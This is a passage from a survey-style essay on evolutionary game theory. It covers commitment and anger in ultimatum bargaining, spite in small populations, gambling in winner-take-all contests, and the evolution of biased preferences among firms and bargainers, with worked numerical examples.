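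In the £10 example, 55 per cent accuracy would not give rejecters an advantage if proposers offered £4 to anyone who looks like a rejecter and £1 to everyone else. Suppose proposers are right 55 per cent of the time about both types. A rejecter turns down £1, so she earns 0.55 × 4 = £2.20 on average. An accepter earns 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 1 = £2.35, because she gets £4 when proposers mistake her for a rejecter and accepts £1 when they don't. Rejecters would come out ahead only if proposers were right more than 57 per cent of the time.

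A proposer who meets the responder has more to go on than a photo, and a responder who rejects only the very worst offers loses less when proposers can't tell that she would reject them. Still, the example suggests that a resting face is at best a marginal guide to temper, and that a temper needs a more visible sign to be worth having.

### Anger at the bargaining table

*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, 2014) tested whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, 870 people played online, dividing $1.00 in each game. Proposers read the responder's demand for either 50 or 70 per cent of the money and watched a clip of an angry or neutral face.

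The angry face raised offers when the responder demanded 70 per cent, but made no difference when the responder demanded half. This fits the theory well, because most people would already believe that a responder might reject less than half, so only the larger demand needed an angry face to make it credible. Because the researchers chose which face each proposer saw, the experiment shows that people respond to angry faces, but not that angry faces accurately predict who will reject an offer.

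Anger does not win concessions from everyone. Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, had people read about a negotiator who was or was not angry. In a second experiment, they had pairs negotiate face to face and advised one member of each pair to show either anger or no emotion. In both experiments, people with poor alternatives to a deal conceded more to an angry opponent than to one who was not angry, while those with good alternatives had no reason to give in. In the face-to-face negotiations, anger won concessions by making the negotiator seem tough.

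How people respond to anger also depends on whether they consider it acceptable. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural Reactions to Anger Expression can Affect Negotiation Outcomes* describes a study in which Asian and Asian American negotiators conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. When the researchers told them that showing anger was acceptable in the study, they conceded more. European Americans became less willing to concede when told that it was unacceptable. The strength of the anger matters too. Rice Business' *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting?* describes research by Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett in which some anger got better results than none, but too much caused problems.

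An angry negotiator may therefore get a concession, a refusal or a lasting grudge, depending on the opponent. An inherited temper would spread only if it did well on average across these opponents, and none of these experiments measured that.

### Faking it

If an angry face wins concessions, people can gain by faking one. A mimic takes the better offer if it comes and accepts the worse one if it doesn't, so he does better than the truly angry person, who gives up material gains whenever he rejects an offer. But as mimics spread, an angry face becomes a less reliable sign of real anger, and opponents should start to ignore it. Once opponents can't tell who is committed to rejecting bad offers, the commitment no longer brings an advantage. Alger and Weibull (2018) report in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* that evolution favours material self-interest in large, well-mixed populations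 where preferences are hidden.

Sceptics include Binmore (2006), who complains in *Why Cooperate* that the idea of people reliably signalling their dispositions keeps coming back. He counts himself among the "old Hobbists", who explain cooperation largely by rational self-interest.

Frank's reply was that some expressions are hard to produce on purpose. He drew on the psychologist Paul Ekman, who found that only about one person in ten can deliberately pull down the corners of the mouth without moving the chin muscle, though people do it without trying when they are sad. Few people can blush at will either. The signal also doesn't have to be perfect. In Frank's model, mimics become easier to catch as they become more common, because more people find it worthwhile to look closely. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes how an arms race of this kind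 could end with both sides investing just to stay where they are.

Later experiments partly support him. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, found that people who faked anger in a face-to-face negotiation faced higher demands than people who showed no emotion, because their opponents trusted them less. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations*, a second experiment used videos in which an actor made the same offer but was either neutral, faking anger, or angry after recalling something that had made him so. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It’s Real* reports that the participants, who were selling a car, asked the highest price of the buyer who faked anger and the lowest price of the one who felt it.

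*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna, Mislin and colleagues, 2016) reports four studies in which feigned anger brought little immediate benefit. It provoked real anger and reduced trust on both sides, which made it harder to carry out the deal and to do business again. Faking anger would therefore hurt mimics who deal with the same people repeatedly, even if it worked the first time.

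Anger is easier to fake in writing than in person, because a written report doesn't require control of the facial muscles. Innovations Report's *Don't Worry, be Angry* describes a bargaining experiment in which responders could report their anger to proposers. Most did, and proposers made more generous offers. The researchers reasoned that proposers feared an irrational refusal.

The car experiment also raises a problem for Frank. The buyer who got the best price was an actor too, and he had made himself angry on purpose by thinking about something else. People who can do this have a signal that opponents believe, and they can choose when to use it. They may be very good mimics who would still calm down and accept a poor offer, or they may have really bound themselves by becoming too angry to accept one. Côté and colleagues measured what the sellers demanded, so their results cannot show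 which is true.

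## 1988 to 1999: selection for risk-taking and for beating rivals

A temper benefits its owner only if an opponent sees it and gives way, but two other traits can spread without anyone giving way. One is a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm rivals, which is an advantage if the rivals lose more. The other is a willingness to gamble, which can be an advantage if only the winner's score counts. Between 1988 and 1999, economists found that selection favours harming rivals most when there are few of them, and gambling most when there are many.

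### Doing worse but finishing ahead

The usual definition of an ESS assumes an infinite population, in which one animal's actions cannot change the average. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to finite populations. He found that the stable strategy in a finite population is "spiteful", meaning that a player acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. Players are more spiteful in smaller populations.

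A type spreads by scoring more than the others, even if its own score is low. Suppose an act lowers the actor's score by 1 and one rival's by 5. In a population of two, the actor finishes 4 ahead. In a population of eleven, the rival's loss lowers the average of the ten others by only 0.5, so the actor finishes 0.5 behind that average.

The hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 10 shows how much this can matter. In a large population, Hawks settle at 40 per cent. Now let there be only *n* animals, each of which meets every other, and let all but one be Hawks. The lone Dove scores 0. Each Hawk gains 4 from the Dove and loses 3 to each of the *n* − 2 other Hawks, so it averages

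(4 − 3(*n* − 2))/(*n* − 1)

When one animal in the population is a Dove and the rest are Hawks, the Dove gets 0 and each Hawk averages 4 in a population of two, 0.5 in a population of three and −0.67 in a population of four. Hawks therefore resist a Dove in populations of two or three, but not in larger ones. In a population of three Hawks, for example, each averages −3. If one turns Dove, its own payoff rises by 3 to 0, but the other two gain 3.5 each and reach 0.5, because one of their two opponents is now a Dove.

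For other values of V and C, where C is the larger, the Hawks stay ahead as long as V + (*n* − 2)(V − C)/2 is above zero. Rearranged, the condition is

*n* < 2C/(C − V)

With V = 4 and C = 10, the limit is 3.33. If C is only 5, the limit rises to 10, so an all-Hawk population of up to nine can keep out a Dove. If C is 40, the limit is 2.22. The limit stays above 2 however large C is, so all Hawk is always stable with two animals. In Chicken, two drivers who crash lose 100 each, so neither falls behind the other, but a driver who swerves alone does.

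Animals might also attack only some of the time. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, quotes Schaffer's finding that they then attack more often in smaller populations. In this game, the stable chance of attacking is V/C multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 2), up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

| Animals in the population | Stable chance of attacking | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
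| 3 | 100% | −3.0 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.2 |
| 5 | 67% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 41% | 1.17 |
| No limit | 40% | 1.2 |

With five or fewer animals, all of them would do better if they never met. The effect of small numbers has almost disappeared by a hundred animals.

According to *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010), a strategy in a two-player game is stable if it scores at least as much against any alternative as the alternative scores against it. Two players who cared only about the difference between their scores would also choose such a strategy. Selection in a tiny population can therefore produce agents that behave as if they wanted to beat each other, whatever they actually want.

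### Firms and countries

Companies often compete in groups this small. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that the firms that survive are those that maximise profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, replied that this may not hold when a firm is big enough to affect its competitors. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it lowers the profit-maximisers' chances more, it is still likely to outlast them.

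Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm makes 5 units instead, the price falls to 3, and that firm earns 15 while its rival earns 12. If the more profitable firm is the one that survives or that others copy, output keeps rising until both firms make 6 units, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

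Unlike the spiteful fisher in Alger's example, the firm that makes 5 units gets ahead of its rival even if the rival does not cut back. It also loses money in absolute terms, which the fisher did not. Its advantage depends on market power, because a firm with thousands of competitors cannot move the price enough to hurt them.

In *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2013), Konrad and Morath applied Schaffer's idea to small sets of countries, such as neighbours in one region. Each country can accept a peaceful division of something valuable or start a war. Countries whose preferences are stable in Schaffer's sense reject a wider range of peaceful divisions than countries that care only about their own payoffs.

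These results are limited because Neill's formulas, like Schaffer's, leave out chance. In a population of three, a single accident can remove the better type. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* describes a stricter standard for finite populations, under which selection must also oppose a takeover by random drift.

Harmful behavior can survive even in large populations if it doesn't lower the harmer's own score. In one of Neill's examples, ordinary players score 2 against each other and 0 against a mutant, while the mutant scores 2 against them and −1 against another mutant. A lone mutant averages 2 because it never meets another mutant. Everyone else averages slightly less than 2, however large the population, because they sometimes meet the mutant. The advantage disappears once there are three mutants.

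A spiteful firm may know exactly what its spite will cost, so it doesn't need to tolerate risk. It also makes no threat. Of the traits in this debate, spite is the closest to a willingness to fight.

### Do winner-take-all contests breed gamblers?

In a patent race, the firm that comes second gets nothing, just like a firm that fails completely. In some species, a few males father most of the young. Researchers who followed one group of elephant seals found that fewer than one male in ten ever bred. In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) only partly confirmed what they describe as a long-standing conjecture that such contests reward gambling on a spectacular result.

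In their main model, each individual inherits its parent's choice of gamble. A very large population splits at random into groups of *m*. In each group, the individual with the highest result leaves *m* offspring, and the rest leave none.

Two of their gambles each compete against a safe option that always gives 1. One gives 1.5 two times in three and otherwise 0. The other gives 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25. Both are riskier than the safe option but have the same average. In groups of two, the 1.5 gamble spreads because it beats the safe option two times in three, while the 2.5 gamble dies out because it loses two times in three.

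When individuals compete in pairs, selection therefore favours whichever choice usually comes out ahead, which may be the cautious one. It may not even produce consistent preferences, because the 1.5 gamble usually beats the safe option, the safe option usually beats the 2.5 gamble, and the 2.5 gamble beats the 1.5 gamble five times in nine.

Larger groups help the 2.5 gamble. A single gambler among nine cautious players wins one time in three, while an equal share of wins would be one in ten. With *k* gamblers in a group of *m*, one of them wins unless all of them fail, which gives them a combined chance of

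1 − (2/3)^*k*

Gamblers gain ground when their combined chance of winning exceeds their share of the group, *k*/*m*. In groups of two or three, the cautious type takes over. In groups of four, both types persist because three gamblers together win only 70 per cent of the time, less than their 75 per cent share. Gamblers settle at about 72 per cent of the population. In groups of five or more, they take over completely.

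Dekel and Scotchmer prove a general version of this. In large enough groups, selection favours the gamble with the better chance of producing the very highest results, a property they call tail dominance, and the gamble's other results hardly matter. By the same reasoning, a gamble that gives 3 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing would drive out a guaranteed 1 in groups of 650, even though it averages only 0.03.

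In this model, selection favors a gamble among a few rivals only if it wins more than half the time, or close to it, while among many rivals an occasional big win is enough. The model therefore gives no general support to the popular idea that a race between two or three rivals selects for risk-taking.

Dekel and Scotchmer also considered a single contest that includes the whole population. They had expected it to favour risk-taking more strongly than small contests do, but it favoured it less. For example, a gamble with an equal chance of giving 1 or 2 is never worse than one with an equal chance of giving 0 or 2, and it takes over when many small groups compete separately. But in one enormous contest, the winner almost always has a 2 and is about as likely to come from either type, so the population flips between the two types at roughly equal intervals. In such a contest, a gamble reliably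 takes over only if its best result is higher than the alternative's best.

Other contests favor caution more. Dekel and Scotchmer mention a 1995 model by Karl Wärneryd in which competitors spend resources to win a prize. Many attitudes to risk can survive in this model because the competitors use up the value of the prize in fighting for it. In the unusual case where only one attitude survives, it is the one closest to indifference about risk.

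Dekel and Scotchmer were also careful about applying their result to people. They reviewed research finding that men take more risks than women and that hormones affect risk-taking in several mammals, and called the evidence "at best indirect". None of it shows that winner-take-all contests among our ancestors produced the difference between men and women.

### Gambling without a taste for it

In these models an individual gambles because it inherited that choice, whereas a flexible competitor might gamble only when it helps. The economist Rtischev gives an example from sailing. A boat that is behind may take a different course from the leader even if it expects that course to be slower, because following the leader guarantees second place, while on the other course it might win if the wind changes.

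*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a winner-takes-all race in which competitors can make risky moves or drop out at any time. Competitors make a risky move with a low average return only when they are behind, but both leader and follower make one with a high average return, because it is a good investment in either position.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes a similar argument about mating from a 1979 model by Paul Rubin and Chris Paul. In the model, a young, poor male needs to cross a threshold of wealth and has little to lose by gambling to reach it. Like Grafen's desperado, he might stop once his position improved. Someone who watches only the losers of a contest could therefore mistake a response to circumstances for an inherited taste for risk, which would also appear in the leaders.

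### Risks that strike one at a time or all at once

In the winner-take-all model, the best performer in a group leaves *m* offspring even if every member does badly, so the population stays the same size. Without that guarantee, it matters a great deal whether risk-takers fail separately or together.

Suppose a gamble multiplies an individual's descendants by 3 or by 0.2 in each generation, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.6. If many individuals gamble independently, about half succeed in each generation, and their total number grows by a factor of about 1.6. After ten generations, a million gamblers become about 110 million.

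Now suppose all the gamblers share the same luck. A good generation and a bad one together multiply their numbers by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so in the long run their numbers are multiplied by the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77, per generation. After five good generations and five bad ones, the million gamblers have shrunk to about 78,000, while a million of a cautious type that just replaces itself would still number a million.

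The average outcome after ten generations is 110 million whether or not the luck is shared. But when it is shared, that average depends on a few extraordinary runs of good generations, and after a hundred generations the gamblers have less than a 3 per cent chance of being more numerous than when they began.

A population grows at the arithmetic mean of the possible growth factors when its members face independent risks, and at the geometric mean, which is lower, when they share the same risks. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, state this general rule and trace it to a 1969 paper by Lewontin and Dan Cohen. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concluded that selection in a changing environment favours a type that is less averse to risks that strike individuals separately than to risks that strike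 everyone who takes them. This type should treat two gambles differently even when its own chances are the same in both.

Rare disasters can matter more to selection than ordinary years do. In an example that Robson's 2001 article takes from Theodore Bergstrom, squirrels gather nuts for a winter that may be short or long. Gathering is dangerous, so squirrels that store enough for a long winter have a one-in-two chance of surviving the autumn, while those that store only enough for a short winter have a three-in-four chance. The squirrels that store less do better almost every year, but they all die in the first long winter.

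The best type in Bergstrom's example mixes caution and risk. If one winter in ten is long, each member has a 30 per cent chance of storing enough for a long winter. Most members take the risk of storing less, and the rest allow the type to survive when a long winter comes.

The same applies to the gamble that multiplies numbers by 3 or 0.2. If 37.5 per cent of a type gamble and the others take a safe factor of 1, good years multiply its numbers by 1.75 and bad years by 0.7. The long-run factor is about 1.11, which is higher than if all of them gambled or none did. The type must keep producing both gamblers and cautious members, because gamblers whose offspring all gamble would still dwindle. Heller and Nehama show that a population whose members differ in their aversion to risk can achieve the best mixture. Its boldest members are indifferent to risk, so none seek it.

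### Exceptions to the penalty on shared risk

Later work found that the penalty depends on how the risk operates. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes modeled births and deaths as happening continuously. If good and bad times only change birth and death rates, shared and separate risks can lead to the same long-run growth. They treated disasters that suddenly cut the population as a different kind of risk. Such a disaster multiplies the population by a fraction, as the bad outcome of the gamble above does. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, took age into account and found conditions in which shared risk to the fertility of the young speeds up growth.

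Selection favours gambling more strongly when offspring inherit the result of a gamble as well as the readiness to take it. A hunter might try a new technique and teach it to her children if it works. Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, consider a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a birth rate of 5 per cent a year and a 90 per cent chance of no births. The average birth rate is 0.5 per cent a year. But if children keep their parents' result, and each individual has only a 1 per cent chance per year of drawing a new one, the successful families soon make up most of the population. By Heller and Robson's formula, the population then grows at about 4.1 per cent a year.

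Selection here favours long shots, as it does in large winner-take-all contests. Because each additional unit of resources usually adds fewer offspring than the last, Heller and Robson still expect caution about most gambles over food or wealth, except those that offer a small chance of a very large prize.

Small populations lose part of this benefit. Heller and Robson simulated 3,000 individuals in 300 family groups whose members shared their luck. When individuals rarely moved between groups, a couple of lucky groups ended up with most of the population. A change in those groups' luck then affected nearly everyone, and the population eventually died out. With more movement between groups, the population grew roughly as the theory predicted.

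### When the cautious suffer too

In Robson's model, a shared risk falls only on those who take it. For example, squirrels that stored enough food survive a long winter. Some risks also fall on those who refused them, and that changes the result.

Suppose recklessness gives an individual 20 per cent more offspring, but in one generation out of ten, on average, a disaster kills 90 per cent of those it strikes. Without a disaster, cautious individuals just replace themselves. The table gives each type's long-run growth factor per generation.

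| Who the disaster strikes | Reckless type | Cautious type |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless individuals, one at a time | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| All reckless individuals together | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Everyone, reckless or cautious | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Caution wins only in the middle row. In the bottom row, the reckless type does exactly as badly as in the middle row, but its failures also hit the cautious type, so the reckless become a larger share of a shrinking population. Later work on AI races modeled this case. Selection therefore favors gambling most when many competitors are fighting over rank, and when failures either strike gamblers separately or hit their cautious rivals just as hard.

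A separate population with no reckless members would keep its factor of 1.00 and eventually outnumber the mixed one. Selection between populations could then favour caution, but only if the disaster in one population cannot reach the other.

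## 1992 to 2007: the evolution of preferences

A threat, unlike spite or gambling, needs a rival who reacts to it. A theory of how threat-making types spread must therefore include rivals who notice whom they are facing and choose accordingly, which Hawks and Doves cannot do. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a method in which evolution shapes what agents want, and the agents then choose their own actions.

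### From preferences to fitness and back

Evolutionary game theory had assumed that genes fix behaviour. Güth and Peleg accept this for plants, but argue that more developed species face far too many different choices for genes to fix the response to each. Such animals could instead inherit preferences and work out what to do in each case.

The method, called the indirect evolutionary approach, runs in a loop. Each individual inherits some preferences. Two individuals meet and, in the basic version, each can see what the other wants. They play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their preferences. Their choices determine their material payoffs, which count as fitness. Types with higher average fitness become more common, which changes whom everyone is likely to meet next. Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, stress that fitness depends on the choices but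 does not motivate them.

A type can become more common in several ways. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, mention children inheriting or learning their parents' preferences, and people imitating the successful. Successful individuals might also take part in a larger share of all dealings, an explanation that fits firms easily. In each case, the models assume that behaviour settles long before the mix of preferences changes.

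Güth and Yaari's example was a simple game in which a taste for reciprocity was stable. Güth's *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995) applied the method to people who answer harm with harm, even though the damage is already done. These people resemble the Retaliator of 1973, except that they have a reason to retaliate, and an opponent who knows this can decide to leave them alone.

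If nobody else's choice affects the outcome, preferences that differ from fitness only lead to mistakes. Alger and Weibull confirm that selection then removes any such preference that changes behaviour, at least among agents who perceive their situation correctly.

### Committed fighters among flexible opponents

In the same hawk-dove contest, with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, suppose that everyone is at first flexible and cares only about his own fitness. When two flexible types meet, neither knows that the other will yield, so they play the mixed equilibrium. Each attacks with 40 per cent probability and earns 1.2 on average.

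Now a committed type appears that attacks everyone it meets. A flexible opponent recognises it and yields, because getting nothing is better than an average loss of 3. The table gives the average payoff to the type in the row.

| | Against a committed type | Against a flexible type |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed** | −3 | 4 |
| **Flexible** | 0 | 1.2 |

The first committed type earns 4 in nearly every contest, over three times as much as the flexible types around it. As committed types spread, they meet each other more often. If they make up a share *p* of the population, they earn 4(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 4 − 7*p*, and flexible types earn 1.2(1 − *p*). These payoffs are equal when 5.8*p* = 2.8, so committed types settle at about 48 per cent.

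Alger and Weibull credit this kind of analysis to a 1995 paper by Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull. In their own example the injury costs only 6, and committed types settle at ten in thirteen. If *v* stands for V/C, the stable share in general is

*v*(1 + *v*)/(1 + *v*²)

This is always more than *v*, the share of Hawks in the original game, as long as the loss from injury exceeds the value of the prize. The share is higher because opponents who can recognise a fighter avoid fighting it by giving it the prize.

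The result also depends on how flexible types treat each other. If they share the prize peacefully, so that each gets 2, the share of committed types settles at 40 per cent, where 4 − 7*p* = 2(1 − *p*).

| Population | Committed types | Meetings that are fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible types who contest the prize | none | 16% | 1.2 |
| The same, after committed types spread | 48% | 28% | 0.62 |
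| Flexible types who share the prize | none | 0% | 2.0 |
| The same, after committed types spread | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |

Flexible types who share have the same payoffs as Doves, so the last row repeats the result of the original game. When flexible types contest the prize among themselves, they are worse off, so committed types can become more common before they lose their advantage. In the second row, most fights are between two committed types, and fights between flexible types account for only about 4 of the 28 percentage points.

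A type that always yields cannot invade the mixture of flexible and committed types, because everyone recognises it and attacks, leaving it with nothing.

Committed types would do worse if they met each other more often than they would by chance. A rare committed type that meets another with probability *r* earns 4 − 7*r*, which is less than a flexible type's 1.2 once *r* exceeds 40 per cent. Alger and Weibull note that a sibling of someone with a rare inherited trait may have a one-in-two chance of sharing it. At those odds, committed types could not spread from small numbers in a population where every contest was between siblings.

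Suppose a type attacks everyone except its own kind, with whom it shares. It does as well as a committed type against outsiders and earns 2 instead of −3 against its own kind, so it would replace the committed types and eventually the flexible ones too. The fighting would then stop. Alger and Weibull describe a similar invasion in the prisoner's dilemma, where some players cheat selfish opponents but cooperate with each other. Visible preferences can therefore help peaceful types too, provided they are dangerous to everyone else and can recognize their own kind.

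The payoffs do not show why a committed type attacks. It might enjoy fighting, wrongly believe that an injury means a loss of 3 instead of 10, or like gambling so much that it prefers an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10 to a certain zero. Flexible opponents would yield to all of these agents, and the agents would have equal fitness in this game. So even if selection produced a population of fighters, this would not show that it had favoured a taste for risk.

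### Overvaluing one's own output

Most economic competition is a matter of degree, and so are most preferences. Consider two firms that sell the same product at no cost. One makes *x* units and the other makes *y*, the price is *a* − *x* − *y*, and the first firm earns

*x*(*a* − *x* − *y*)

Suppose that each firm overvalues its own output by *b*. It acts as if every unit brought in *b* more than it really does. Writing *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the two biases, the first firm maximises *x*(*a* + *b*₁ − *x* − *y*), so its best output is (*a* + *b*₁ − *y*)/2. The second firm does the same with its own bias. Solving the two equations together gives

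*x* = (*a* + 2*b*₁ − *b*₂)/3

The first firm's bias raises its own output by two-thirds of *b*₁, and lowers the other's output by one-third of *b*₁. Its true earnings are

(*a* + 2*b*₁ − *b*₂)(*a* − *b*₁ − *b*₂)/9

These earnings rise with *b*₁ as long as *a* − 4*b*₁ − *b*₂ is positive, so the most profitable bias is (*a* − *b*₂)/4, which is *a*/4 against an unbiased rival. A bias is stable when it is the most profitable one against rivals who share it, which means *b* = (*a* − *b*)/4, or *b* = *a*/5.

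Each firm then makes 2*a*/5 units, the price falls to *a*/5, and each earns 2*a*²/25. Two unbiased firms would each make *a*/3 units and earn *a*²/9. The bias spreads because it is profitable, but once every firm has it, each earns 28 per cent less than if none did. With *a* = 12, the stable bias is 2.4.

| | Output | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Two unbiased firms, each | 4.0 | 16.00 |
| Biased firm facing an unbiased one | 5.6 | 17.92 |
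| Unbiased firm facing a biased one | 3.2 | 10.24 |
| Two biased firms, each | 4.8 | 11.52 |

Against any rival, the biased firm does better than an unbiased firm would. An unbiased newcomer among biased firms earns 10.24 while they earn 11.52, so unbiased firms cannot spread again.

In Schaffer's version of this industry, output rose until neither firm earned anything, because a firm could get ahead just by hurting its only competitor. Here each firm belongs to a large population whose members meet in pairs, so a firm gains nothing from its rival's loss and benefits only when the rival cuts its output.

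In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) studied a more general version in which the rival's output matters less than one's own. They also proved that if the population starts with every bias in a wide range, however unevenly spread, all but one eventually die out, which is a stronger result than stability.

Firm owners can create the same bias deliberately. Alger and Weibull compare preference evolution with a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in which each firm's owner chooses how to reward its manager. Suppose the price is 15 minus total output and each unit costs 3 to make. In equilibrium, the owners base the managers' pay 20 per cent on profit and 80 per cent on sales revenue. The managers then act as if each unit cost 0.6 to make, so they overvalue it by 2.4, exactly the bias that selection would have produced. The rival must know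 the contract, for the same reason that Schelling's buyer had to show the seller his bet.

### When the rival pushes back

A bias towards higher output spreads among these firms because the rival responds by producing less. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes, meaning that if I push harder, my rival's best reply is to back off. With strategic complements, his best reply is to push harder too.

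Competition over prices often works the second way. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and a shop charging *p* has 12 − *p* + *q*/2 customers when its neighbour charges *q*. Unbiased shops each charge 8 and earn 64. If a shop overestimates how many customers it will have, it charges more. The neighbour can then charge more too, which sends customers back to the first shop. Heifetz and colleagues' formula implies that selection leads each shop to overestimate by about 1.09 customers, so that each charges about 8.73 and earns about 66.6.

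The firms and the shops both exaggerate the return to their own actions. This mistake leads the firms to oversupply the market and makes the shops reluctant to undercut each other. A shop that liked undercutting would bring its neighbour's price down too and end up worse off.

In both cases, a small bias spreads if it shifts the rival's action in a direction that benefits the biased agent. Whether it does depends on how the rival responds and on whether the rival's action helps or harms the agent.

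| | Rival responds by doing less | Rival responds by doing more |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's action harms me** | Selection favours doing more, as with output | Selection favours doing less, as with price cuts |
| **Rival's action helps me** | Selection favours doing less, as with shared chores | Selection favours doing more, as with teamwork |

The left column contains the aggressive and selfish outcomes, and the right column the gentle ones. The hawk-dove game belongs in the top left. In that game, a player who attacks instead of yielding gains 2 if the opponent yields but loses 3 if the opponent attacks, so an opponent who expects an attack has a reason to back off.

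Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, first drew this distinction for preferences about other people's payoffs. In the version they published in 1998, individuals could care about each other or only about themselves. Altruism was stable when actions were complements, and self-interest was stable when they were substitutes. Two papers published in 2000, one by Friedel Bolle and one by Alex Possajennikov, also allowed for spite, which Bester and Güth had left out, and found that it displaces self-interest when actions are substitutes.

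Alger's formula for the stable weight on the other's fitness can be applied to the two people fishing in one lake. The stable type is less spiteful than in the earlier example, counting each unit of the other's fitness as a loss of a fifth of a unit instead of half. Each person then earns about 15.6, compared with 16 if both were selfish. If each person's effort instead raised the return to the other's effort by as much as it lowers it in the lake, the stable type would value each unit of the other's fitness at a third of a unit of its own. Both would work harder than selfish people would, and each would earn about 46.9 instead of 44.4.

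Alger and Weibull suggest that this could be tested by comparing peoples who lived by hunting with those who lived by gathering. Hunting big game needs teamwork, so the hunters' efforts are complements. People who gather roots and berries may get in each other's way when food is scarce. Other things being equal, the hunting peoples should have evolved more altruism. But real populations rarely face only one kind of game. Two hostile countries may match each other's weapons for years, which is a game of complements, and then face a crisis in which one has to back down. Selection would push their leaders' preferences in opposite directions at the two stages.

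The preferences that evolve also depend on which ones are available. If the two firms with *a* = 12 can differ only in spite, and not in how much they overvalue their output, Alger's formula gives a stable weight of minus one-third. Each firm then makes 4.5 units and earns 13.5, rather than 11.52. Nobody knows in advance which variations a real population contains, so the models predict the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

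### Obstinate and tough bargainers

In bargaining, a committed type can insist on a share instead of starting a fight. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (1997), by the economist Tore Ellingsen, considers obstinate bargainers, who stick to a demand whoever they face, and others who adapt to their opponent.

An example shows how obstinacy could spread. Two people divide 10, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. Obstinate types always demand 8. A flexible type who meets one takes the remaining 2, and two flexible types split evenly. With a share *p* of obstinate types, an obstinate bargainer earns 8(1 − *p*) on average and a flexible one earns 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*). The two types earn the same when 60 per cent of people are obstinate. At that point, more than a third of meetings end without a deal, and the average payoff is 3.2 instead of the 5 people would get if everyone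 were flexible.

Greedier demands make obstinacy more common. If obstinate types demand 6, they settle at 20 per cent of the population, but if they demand 9, they settle at 80 per cent and the average payoff drops to 1.8. This happens because a demand for 9 leaves flexible types so little that obstinate types must have a great many failed deals before their average payoff falls to the flexible types' average payoff. A bargainer who demands 9 can also invade the population where obstinate types demand 8.

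Obstinate people need not be greedy. In a population where everyone insists on exactly half, each person earns 5 and someone who demands 8 gets nothing. But flexible types also earn 5 there, so they can become more common by chance, as Mice did among Retaliators. Once they exceed 62.5 per cent of the population, demanding 8 earns more than insisting on half.

Flexible types in this example know exactly what is at stake, so they always reach a deal. But bargainers often do not know how much the other side needs a deal. Heifetz and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev found that "tough" behaviour emerges in an important class of such bargains.

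To see how toughness could be selected, suppose a seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £60. The buyer values the item at £60, cannot see the cost, and makes one offer. If the seller accepts any offer above her cost, the buyer does best to offer £30. She accepts half the time and gains an average of £7.50 over all encounters. If she is instead visibly tough and refuses any deal that earns her less than £20, the buyer's best offer rises to £40. She then accepts only when her cost is below £20, which is a third of the time, but she gains an average of £30 when she accepts and £10 over all encounters.

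The seller does best with a toughness of £20, because being any tougher would lose her more in missed sales than it gained in price. The buyer's average gain falls from £15 to £6.67, and the two together lose nearly £6 per encounter because they miss some sales that would have benefited both. The tough seller has to carry out her threat regularly, unlike a rejecter in the ultimatum game whom every proposer recognises. Her toughness is still an advantage to her, however many other sellers share it.

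### Almost every game

Heifetz and colleagues proved a general theorem, answering the possible objection that economists had picked their examples to suit the result. In almost every game of a broad class, and for almost any way in which preferences can depart from fitness, an agent gains from at least a slight departure in one direction or the other. In these games, selection therefore never leads to a population of pure fitness-maximisers.

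The argument compares two effects of a small bias. The direct effect is that the agent no longer chooses its best action, which barely lowers its payoff because small changes near the best action make little difference. The indirect effect comes from the rival's response and need not be as small.

In the example of two firms with *a* = 12, a bias of 0.12 would lead one firm to make 4.06 units and lower its profit by 0.0036 if its rival kept making 4. But the rival cuts back to 3.96, and the biased firm makes 4.08 and earns about 16.16, a gain of nearly 0.16. Halving the bias would roughly halve the gain but cut the direct loss to a quarter, so for a small enough bias, the indirect effect through the rival's output always outweighs the direct loss.

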